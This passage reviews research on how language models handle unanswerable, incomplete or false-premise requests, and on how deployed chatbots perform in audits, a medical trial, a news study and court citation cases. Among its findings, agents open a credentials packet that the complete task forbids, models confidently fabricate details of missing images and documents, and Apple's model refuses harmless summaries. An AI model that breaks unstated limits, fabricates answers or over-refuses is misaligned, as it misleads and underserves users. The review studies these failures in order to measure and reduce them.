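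The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models. The researchers also cut off reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and forced an answer, which may have hurt models that reason at length. A small Llama model classified which replies were abstentions, and its labels matched those of human markers 88% of the time.

A later study, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), supports the main finding. It compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six open models. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were better at abstaining. This pattern came mainly from four of the six pairs. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than a group of 83 people, but the people had an easier task because they saw examples of both kinds of question and chose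 between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable" before writing anything.

### Detecting a gap and acting on it

A model may answer an unanswerable question because it doesn't notice that the question is unanswerable, or it may notice and answer anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the second failure in five open reasoning models. They used competition problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key condition, and instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing.

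Models failed in two ways. Sometimes a model invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the question. At other times it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. When asked to evaluate an expression containing the undefined symbol ⊗, one model kept noting that the definition was missing but did not stop.

Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had kept repeating its reasoning, it correctly answered "I don't know" at one of these points. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the explanations were often right. This second test is weaker evidence because the prompt reveals that the problem is unanswerable.

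Liu and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using the models' activations. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes were more than 80% accurate, though they might have picked up traces of the editing that made the problems unsolvable. The probes were still useful in practice for monitoring the reasoning and prompting the model towards abstaining when a problem looked unsolvable.

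| Model | Abstained on unsolvable problems | Correct on solvable problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

If the models had lacked any usable signal, the method could not have raised abstention this much at so little cost to accuracy.

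Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured separately whether models detected that information was missing and whether they then abstained. The closed and open models they tested abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. After ordinary reinforcement learning on such questions, one Qwen3 model mentioned the missing information in its reasoning 77.8% of the time but abstained only 63.6% of the time. They then trained models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it was not. With this training, models that detected missing information almost always abstained.

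Stopping early also saves computation. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed no more than about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information. They trained small models with a reward that discouraged reasoning past that point, which raised abstention performance by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

### False premises

Some questions have no answer because they make no sense. Arena, a site that compares AI models, describes a test called BullshitBench, whose 100 questions combine real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics in meaningless ways. Three AI judges check whether the model rejects the question, partly objects or answers as though it were valid.

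Across 88 configurations of models and reasoning settings, the share of clear rejections ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached 48%. More reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it made the results worse, which agrees with the findings on abstention. However, Claude Opus 4.1, an earlier model, scored 43%, and the improvement since then suggests that the failure may not be permanent. Arena concludes that developers can probably train for this ability.

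The ranking has two weaknesses. One of the three judges was Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself, and because every question is nonsense, a model that rejected everything would score 100%.

### Instructions with something left out

Most incomplete requests are sensible, and the person who wrote them could supply what is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what AI agents do with such requests. It adapted 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio, repairing software and writing reports. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context (the inputs, sources and tools the agent needs) or the constraints were ambiguous or missing.

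They tested five models in four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages the text it receives. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. *Completion* means that the agent did the work, *compliance* means that it followed the rules of the complete version, and *success* means that it did both. The last column is an estimate of what success would have been if someone had answered the agents' questions.

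| Instructions | Completion | Compliance | Success | Tokens per run | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 | 29.1% |
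| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 | 3.2% |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, problems with the goal lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points. Problems with the constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0 points. Problems with the context lowered completion by about 51 points and raised token use the most, probably because agents compared possible sources.

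In one task, the agent has to find three times for a meeting with a customer and draft the invitation. The complete instructions forbid it to open a "validation packet", and the tool's description warns that the packet exposes protected credentials. The version with missing constraints omits both the ban and the warning. An agent that opens the packet can still propose three good times and write a good invitation, so someone who checks only the times and the invitation will find nothing wrong. The violation appears only in the log of the agent's actions.

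The 4.7% figure makes the agents look more careless than they were, because the version without the ban also includes an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which encourages the action that breaks the hidden rule. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that agents don't guess a rule nobody has given them. It is less informative about how often they break unstated rules when nothing encourages them to.

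The low completion rate for missing goals also needs careful interpretation, because nobody replied to the agents' questions. A run in which the agent sensibly stopped to ask could therefore count as unfinished. To estimate how much replies would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the average for the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. For example, if 30 out of 100 runs contain a question and all 30 fail, but the same agents succeed 80% of the time with complete instructions, the estimate adds 24 successes.

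By this method, replies would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints are missing. This is probably because a missing goal is easy to notice. In one task, the request names an input file and lists some restrictions but never says what to do with the file. The meeting request, however, looks complete without its ban, so the agent has no obvious reason to ask anything. A user who can state only some of the requirements should therefore start with the constraints, as Huang and colleagues also advise.

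The harness strongly affected how often agents asked questions. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked a question in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses. Success on complete instructions did not reliably predict success on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on the complete versions but came fourth and last of the five models on the incomplete versions.

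### Documents and images that never arrived

A failed upload is an everyday case of missing context. Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Expect the Unexpected* with FailSafeQA, a set of 220 questions about American companies' annual reports. They gave 24 models the right report, a badly scanned copy, an unrelated document or no document. OpenAI's o3-mini coped best with poor scans and badly worded questions, but it fabricated information in 41% of cases when the document was missing or irrelevant.

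Almost all the models handled an empty upload worse than the wrong document. Requests to write something, such as a blog post, led to more fabrication than plain questions did. Palmyra-Fin, which belongs to the researchers' own company, Writer, was the model that most often declined when it should have. All these models are now old, but newer ones have shown a similar fault with images.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about pictures without attaching any. On average, the models described details of the missing pictures, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added the kind of instructions testers commonly use, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

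The team asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose each of five kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin, without providing any images. Diagnoses of disease far outnumbered normal results, and melanoma and a severe type of heart attack were among the most common. A person whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a diagnosis of serious disease.

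Models can answer questions about an image correctly without seeing it. On six standard tests of visual understanding, four leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy when the images were removed. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It beat radiologists by more than 10% on average because the wording of the questions and patterns in the test revealed so much about the answers. A correct answer about an image is therefore weak evidence that the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) argues that nobody can tell from the output alone whether an answer about a supplied image is also a mirage, so it compares the model's answers with and without the image.

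*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that three leading vision models answered nearly all of its unanswerable questions under ordinary prompts. A strongly worded instruction to abstain raised the score on these questions from 1% to 41%. Like the probe results, this suggests that the models had some usable signal that ordinary prompts did not bring out.

### Information that the model has but does not use

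Developers often demonstrate a model's grasp of long documents by hiding one sentence in a long text and asking the model to find it. Leading models now do this almost perfectly. According to *SCOUT* (2026), these results are misleading because models still fail when a document only implies the relevant fact or spreads it over several passages.

In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) made the hidden item harder to recognise. They gave models lists of words about 128,000 tokens long, and one task was to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the simplest versions. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added near misses, such as a run of words with one pair swapped, or asked for the longest run, which requires checking the whole list. Some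 practical tasks also require the whole text, such as checking that no other clause in a contract changes the exit charge.

Results on natural text are harder to interpret. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), which supplies whole online discussions, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0% and GPT-5 58.3%. Step-by-step reasoning raised the scores to 66.7% and 60.8%. The models may have overlooked comments or misunderstood them.

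One answer to the problem is to give the model less text at a time. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) stored long documents as files that the model could search, and regularly replaced its work history with a shorter version. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy on a wide range of long tasks with this method. The model can still miss context if it doesn't read the relevant text or if the shortened history omits a detail such as the exit charge.

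Models can also miss instructions that a user spreads over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulated such conversations with 15 models and six kinds of task. Performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received the whole request at once. Models that made a mistake usually did not recover from it.

The simulated users may have made this worse. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that they never corrected a model's wrong assumptions, which a real person might do. It attributes most of the loss in performance to the difference between what users say and how models interpret it, and recovers much of that loss by rewriting the user's messages.

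More recent results separate several ways in which a request can develop. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turned ordinary test questions into conversations that always end with the original question, so the original answer still applies. A user looking for a restaurant in New York might add that she is vegan, change the location to Brooklyn, or switch from finding a restaurant to booking a table. Each kind of change happened twice in a conversation. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

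| Conversation | Mathematics | Database queries | Search | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complete request | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Details added later | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Details changed | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

Adding details later lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 3 points in mathematics, so the large losses seen in 2025 do not carry over to every current model and task. In search, the same change lowered the score by 19 points, perhaps because the model had already searched for the wrong thing. Switching tasks lowered scores most in mathematics and database queries. The programming column covers only 50 problems, so differences of a few points there are unreliable.

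When each turn restated everything the user currently wanted, accuracy on database queries after a task switch rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single complete request. This suggests that the *AM-Bench* estimates are too optimistic, because they assume that an agent that learns something halfway through performs as well as one that knew it from the start. Training may narrow the difference. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that models trained on their own answers to complete requests can learn to avoid most of the loss from details that arrive late.

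### The cost of abstaining too often

Any of these methods, taken too far, can make an assistant refuse questions it could have answered. Kamble and colleagues found that the models best at answering despite poor input were not the best at declining when they lacked a document. Palmyra-Fin, the best at declining, failed to keep giving good answers in 17% of cases where the wording or the scan was poor. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, extra agents that checked the answers increased abstention but reduced accuracy.

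*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can easily lead a model to use a safe fallback, such as "I don't know", too often or too rarely. The model received 1 point for success, 0 for an error and partial credit, c, between 0 and 1, for the fallback. It should therefore attempt a task only when its chance of success is greater than c. In a simple maze test with c at 0.4, standard training methods soon produced an agent that took the safe option every time. With c at 0.1, one of the same methods produced an agent that almost never took it.

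The cause is that the training signal fades as one outcome becomes nearly certain. An agent that falls back 99.9% of the time almost never tries anything else, so it has very little to learn from. Arora and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − c) log(probability of success) + c log(1 − probability of error)

The first term decreases without bound as success becomes rarer, which maintains the incentive to solve the task. On AIME mathematics competition problems, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 points.

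Those figures do not show how often the cautious model declined to answer. Assuming the comparison model answered every problem, it got 20.9% right, while the cautious model got 17.8% right and 8.9% wrong, and declined the remaining 73.3%. About two thirds of the cautious model's answers were correct, compared with about a fifth of the comparison model's, but every problem it declined had a solution, which a stronger model might have found.

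*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that declining a problem that is too hard requires a different signal from declining one that has no answer. A model's uncertainty about its answer can help identify wrong answers, but a single confidence threshold does not reliably identify questions the model should not attempt.

A fair test therefore needs answerable questions too, preferably close copies of the unanswerable ones. *Dr. No* (2026) uses a measure called dual accuracy, which gives credit only if the model answers the solvable version of a question correctly and abstains on the unsolvable version. A model that always answers or always abstains scores zero. If a model gets 90% of the solvable versions right and abstains on 60% of the unsolvable ones, its dual accuracy must be between 50% and 60%.

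Even tests built from matched pairs can mislead a developer, because half of their questions are unanswerable. Suppose that only 5 in 100 real requests are unanswerable, and that a new version of an assistant abstains on 80% of those instead of 40%. That prevents two unsupported answers per 100 requests. If the new version also declines 3% of the other 95, all of which the old one answered correctly, users lose almost three correct answers. The change may still be worthwhile if the unsupported answers are about drug doses, but probably not if they are about restaurants.

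## Evidence from deployed products and the people who use them

Researchers have studied deployed products to learn how often people meet a fault and what they do with the answers they get, which experiments built around one fault cannot show. An audit, which tests a shipped model from the outside, gives an error rate for a fixed set of questions. A randomised trial with members of the public shows whether people do better with a product than without it. Journalists who mark chatbots' answers can judge things that have no answer key, such as whether a news summary misleads. Collected incidents and complaints can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but they give no error rate.

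### An audit of Apple's on-device model

Apple offers app developers a small language model, with about 3 billion parameters, that runs on the user's device. An app can show the model's answers directly, with no larger model or person checking them. Apple's technical report gives results for a specialised version that outside developers cannot use. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the version available to developers, using an ordinary laptop and Apple's public programming interface.

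They gave the model general-knowledge questions, 110 questions with a false premise, and 310 harmless texts to summarise, including emails and news articles. They asked it to state its confidence out of 100 and counted answers rated 80 or above as confident. They ran the same tests on three open models of similar size.

| | Apple | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-premise questions answered confidently | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
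| Harmless summaries refused | 18.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Factual questions answered wrongly but confidently | 67.9% | 66.0% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| Summaries faithful to the text | 86.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |

Apple's model therefore declined too rarely on one task and too often on another. Making it more cautious overall would reduce fabricated answers but increase refused summaries. Apple's more permissive setting for work such as summarising changed the outcome for only one of 304 texts. When the model did summarise, an AI judge rated it the most faithful of the four.

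The model's stated confidence was useless as a warning of errors. It averaged 98.8% on the factual questions, and its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.47, no better than chance. The expected calibration error of 0.70 adds little, because any model that always states 99% confidence and is right less than a third of the time will get a similar figure. The marking may have been a little harsh, since answers had to match the reference exactly after some tidying, and a correct answer in an unexpected form would count as wrong.

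Pandey and colleagues then asked whether a reader could spot the errors another way. For 3,019 confident short answers (858 correct and 2,161 wrong), they measured 15 features that are visible without checking facts, including length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence. A classifier trained on these features had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance.

They describe this as equivalent to chance, which is slightly too strong. They count any result below 0.60 as equivalent, but the plausible range for this one, 0.525 to 0.571, lies entirely above 0.5. The features carry a little information, but far too little for an app to use. They also write that Apple's errors were harder to detect than those of any comparison model, but their figure for Gemma is slightly lower, at 0.542.

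The classifier did not use the meaning of the answers, and the study had no human participants. Someone who knows the subject might immediately recognize an absurd answer. But the result shows that an answer's style doesn't indicate whether it is wrong, which matters most to people who ask because they don't know the subject.

### The price of asking five times

The audit also tested a form of consistency sampling, a fix that any developer could add without access to the model's internals. The app sends the model the same question five times and withholds the answer if the replies differ too much. Agreement among the five replies separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 for the best signal from a single reply.

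On 76 false-premise questions, confident fabrication fell from 75.0% to 2.6%, or from 57 answers to two. The results for 103 factual questions show what this cost. These counts follow from the published percentages:

| | One reply | Five replies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers shown | 44 | 24 |
| Wrong answers shown | 59 | 5 |
| Answers withheld | 0 | 74 |

The repair removed 54 of the 59 wrong answers, but also 20 of the 44 correct ones. Users would get an answer to only 28% of their questions, but 83% of the answers would be right, compared with 43% without the repair.

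The fall from 75% to 3% is less impressive because the repaired system declined 72% of the questions that had an answer, as well as 97% of those that didn't. A developer can loosen the threshold to show more answers, but this also lets through more errors. Generating five replies also takes about five times as much computation as generating one, which on a phone uses more battery and makes the user wait longer. Pandey and colleagues suggest using the check only for questions where a mistake would be serious.

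These rates do not apply to the leading chatbots, which are much larger and can often search the web. A model with 3 billion parameters can store far fewer facts, so a trivia quiz is a hard test for it, and summarising is closer to its intended use. The team did not record which version of Apple's software it tested, and an update could change every figure. More generally, a developer that relies on results for a version it cannot ship does not know how reliable its own app is.

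### A randomised trial of medical advice

Audits don't involve users; the researcher writes a complete question, and nobody has to act on the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a trial published in *Nature Medicine*, compared how well models perform alone with how well people perform when using them.

The trial had 1,298 adult participants in the UK. Each read one or two of ten medical scenarios, written as though the reader had the symptoms. They said what kind of care they needed, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and which medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions without seeing the intended answers.

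The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site.

Given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

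Bean and colleagues also checked whether the model had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in the conversation, so we can see where the knowledge was lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The averages are about 95% and 69%, a drop of roughly 26 percentage points before the model had made a useful suggestion. At least another 34 points were lost between the model's suggestion and the participant's final answer. In at least about half of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant did not name one.

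Missing context caused part of the first loss. The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and in 16 of them the opening message described only part of the problem. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but in the other nine they never did. A doctor would have asked for the missing details, since patients often can't tell which symptoms matter. Thirty transcripts are too few to estimate the proportion precisely, but they show that the problem was common.

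The models also misread what people told them. In two of the transcripts, the model seized on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that was not central to the case. One conversation included both part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

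The trial did not establish that the second loss came from people misreading the replies. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. They therefore chose only slightly better than someone picking at random from the models' suggestions, which is not surprising if the models listed the right condition with one or two wrong ones and gave little help in telling them apart.

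The scoring probably makes the gap between models and people look somewhat larger than it is. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list, so a model that lists several conditions has more chances to match than a person who lists one. The comparison with the control group is less affected, because people wrote the final answers in both groups. That comparison is also more useful for deciding whether to offer such a chatbot to patients, and an audit could not have provided it.

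Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for a trial, would not have predicted the outcome. When the researchers gave the models exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. When GPT-4o played the patient in place of the participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and it had difficulty with different scenarios. This is a reason for caution about the studies of clarifying questions and long conversations that relied on simulated users.

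The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Current assistants have more medical knowledge and may ask about missing symptoms more readily, as one recent model did about missing details in the tests on Indian funds. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but doubt that this will necessarily help the people using them. Only another trial can show whether it does. The participants were also describing symptoms given to them on paper, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully or less coherently.

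### Journalists mark the news

News questions often have no simple answer key, so automatic marking is of limited use. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists evaluate 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from real audiences to the assistants in May and June 2025.

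Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. An answer could have more than one of these problems. Sourcing problems included links that did not support the claim and answers with no source, so the share of answers that were false is closer to the 20% for accuracy than to the overall 45%.

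Gemini substantially raised the overall figure, which would have been about 34% without it. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. The four products had similar rates of accuracy issues, at 18% to 22%, but Gemini had more problems with sourcing.

Many of the factual errors were outdated answers. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as Pope in at least one test, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer that named him as Pope. On bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. These products could search the web, so current information was available to them, but they either did not find it or did not use it.

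Other mistakes were harder to notice. Gemini's answer to the BBC was that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the law banned selling and supplying them. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation's accuracy. Perplexity's answer changed the wording of a union leader's remarks about pay cuts from the article it cited. The new wording sounded just as natural, so a reader would have to open the article to notice the change.

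The failure rate depended heavily on the question. Significant issues other than sourcing appeared in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Fast-moving stories and those involving disputed claims caused the most problems. A different set of 30 questions could therefore have produced a very different overall rate.

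The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters had added. One would expect this if training rewards guessing, though users also want a news service to answer their questions.

A model can be wrong to reject a question. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that no astronauts had been stuck and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. A fault with their spacecraft had kept two astronauts in orbit for nine months instead of eight days. A test made up only of nonsense questions, such as BullshitBench, would not reveal this kind of mistake.

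The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they want AI companies to pay more attention to how their products use journalism, and they also supplied the people who marked the answers. They told the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary users seldom do and which gave the assistants more chances to make sourcing errors. These are reasons to take the sourcing figure less literally than the plain factual errors, which anyone can check.

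The results are also old. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited them in July 2026, after the companies had replaced the underlying models. The assistants were already improving during the study. Among answers that the BBC alone marked, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, even though the second round used free versions and the first mostly used paid ones. Inaccuracy fell less, from 31% to 25%.

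A newer test had more favourable results. The American broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

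This is far from the 69% in the Apple audit, though both tests used false premises. The chatbots are much more capable models, and well-known propaganda often has published rebuttals that a search can find. The NPR result does not show how chatbots handle a breaking story that has no rebuttal yet. An answer that corrects a false claim can also be flawed in other ways. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes audits in which chatbots had their facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that could support conspiracy theories.

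### Invented cases in court

The best-documented harm from confident errors is the citation of invented court decisions in legal filings. In 2023, a Manhattan judge penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against the airline, for filing a brief that cited decisions invented by ChatGPT. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, treats the case as the start of a series that now includes more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide. Most involve people who represented themselves.

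A single incident like this can establish that a failure is possible and show how it happened. Here the model produced plausible case names, the lawyers did not look them up, and the invented cases reached a judge. The incident is also direct evidence that a professional may skip the check, which a laboratory test would have to assume. But one case, or even a thousand, does not show how often such failures happen.

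The 2,000 cases come from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. In May 2025 it held 129 cases from 12 countries, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By 10 October 2026 the count had grown about seventeenfold to 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill.

That growth does not mean that AI tools became less accurate, because an incident count doesn't account for how many filings were prepared with AI. If that number rose from 10,000 to 100,000 while the share containing an invented case fell from 2% to 1%, the number of filings with invented cases would still rise from 200 to 1,000. AI use in law has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer of 2026 said they used it on the job, compared with 80% a year earlier.

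The count also depends on whether anyone notices the false citations. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. A false citation is included only if the person filing it misses it, the other side or the judge notices it, and a decision gives it more than a passing mention. Judges now know to look for such citations. If they notice twice as many as before, the count will double even if the filings haven't changed.

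Other trackers use different rules and get different totals. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a list kept by a barrister, reached 100 British cases in October 2026 by counting suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

Invented cases are also among the easiest legal errors to catch, because anyone with access to a legal database can see that they do not exist. It takes longer to find that a real case does not support the argument, and an argument that damages the client's position may never be noticed. Hicks includes both errors among the mistakes AI makes in legal work, but a count of fake citations omits them. They are the legal equivalents of giving the correct return for the wrong fund plan.

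Measuring an error rate requires asking a tool a known number of questions and checking every answer. A 2025 article did this for leading legal research tools that look up documents before answering, and found that they hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those figures apply to the researchers' questions and to tools that have since changed. But law firms use AI daily, so if rates are anywhere near that level, a few thousand decisions can only reflect a small fraction of the errors. Lawyers must be catching many of the others before filing, and some presumably go unnoticed.

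### What users complain about

Many users post online about the problems they have with chatbots. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, collected discussions of seven chatbots from 51 Reddit forums, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2025. Filtering left 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. They used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the problems people described into the seven categories of a US government framework for AI risk, and its labels matched those of human coders on 87% of a sample of 200.

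Users most often mentioned problems in the category "valid and reliable", which covers whether a system does its job correctly. They raised more concerns about safety and fairness when discussing GPT, about privacy when discussing Gemini, and about security when discussing Claude.

Unreliability is similarly prominent in surveys, and was the most cited concern in Anthropic's 2026 survey of more than 80,000 people. However, Li and colleagues find gaps between the risks users report and those that appear in studies of the systems themselves.

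Neither the forum posts nor the survey can measure how often products fail. Li and colleagues collected top-ranking posts, and posts about ridiculous mistakes tend to be more popular than posts about dull ones. People who had no trouble also had less reason to write. A difference between two products may come from their users, since programmers who work with Claude will talk about security more than people who use ChatGPT for recipes. The category is also too broad to separate miscalculation from a misread request.

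All user reports are also limited because people can complain only about errors they have noticed. If an assistant multiplies 200 by £14.50 and gets £27, the user will see the mistake at once. An investor in the Regular plan who is given the Direct plan's 14.72% will probably not complain. Complaints will therefore overrepresent obvious errors relative to convincing ones.

Complaints can mislead a developer about what to fix, because users notice some kinds of error far more often than others. Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors a week of a kind that users notice half the time, and 300 of a kind that they notice 1% of the time. The developer will receive at most about 50 reports of the first kind and three of the second. If it eliminates the first kind, complaints will fall by about 94%, but three quarters of the errors will remain. A random sample of conversations, checked by people with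 access to the right answers, would show how common each kind is. Sampling costs more than collecting complaints, and it raises privacy questions that voluntary complaints do not.

### Relying on fluent answers

How many errors go unnoticed depends on how carefully people check AI answers, and many people seem to check little. The EBU cites BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links in its answers.

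Source links may do more harm than good if nobody opens them. In the news study, sourcing errors were the most common fault, so a citation was poor evidence that the source contained the claim. Several broadcasters thought the source lists and polished, article-like style made the answers seem more authoritative than they were. More people now rely on such answers. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* that 38% of respondents in a Reuters Institute survey of nine countries had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025.

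What people say about their habits in surveys may differ from what they do when the answer matters. Experiments offer firmer evidence. In one, people accepted about half of an assistant's faulty recommendations after it had asked them questions. In the medical trial, one participant justified a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But trust was not the whole problem in that trial, because many participants were given a correct suggestion and did not use it. Telling them to be more sceptical would not have helped, and might have led them to discard even more good advice.

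Users needed a way to tell which suggestions to believe. Li and colleagues mention earlier research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to over-rely on a model's answers. A developer could easily make an assistant use such phrases more often, but if they are as likely to appear with right answers as with wrong ones, they will lower trust in both. Hedging in Apple's model was almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct, so the app would need another signal, such as disagreement among repeated answers, to decide when to show a warning.

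## Comparisons across models: when many systems make the same mistake

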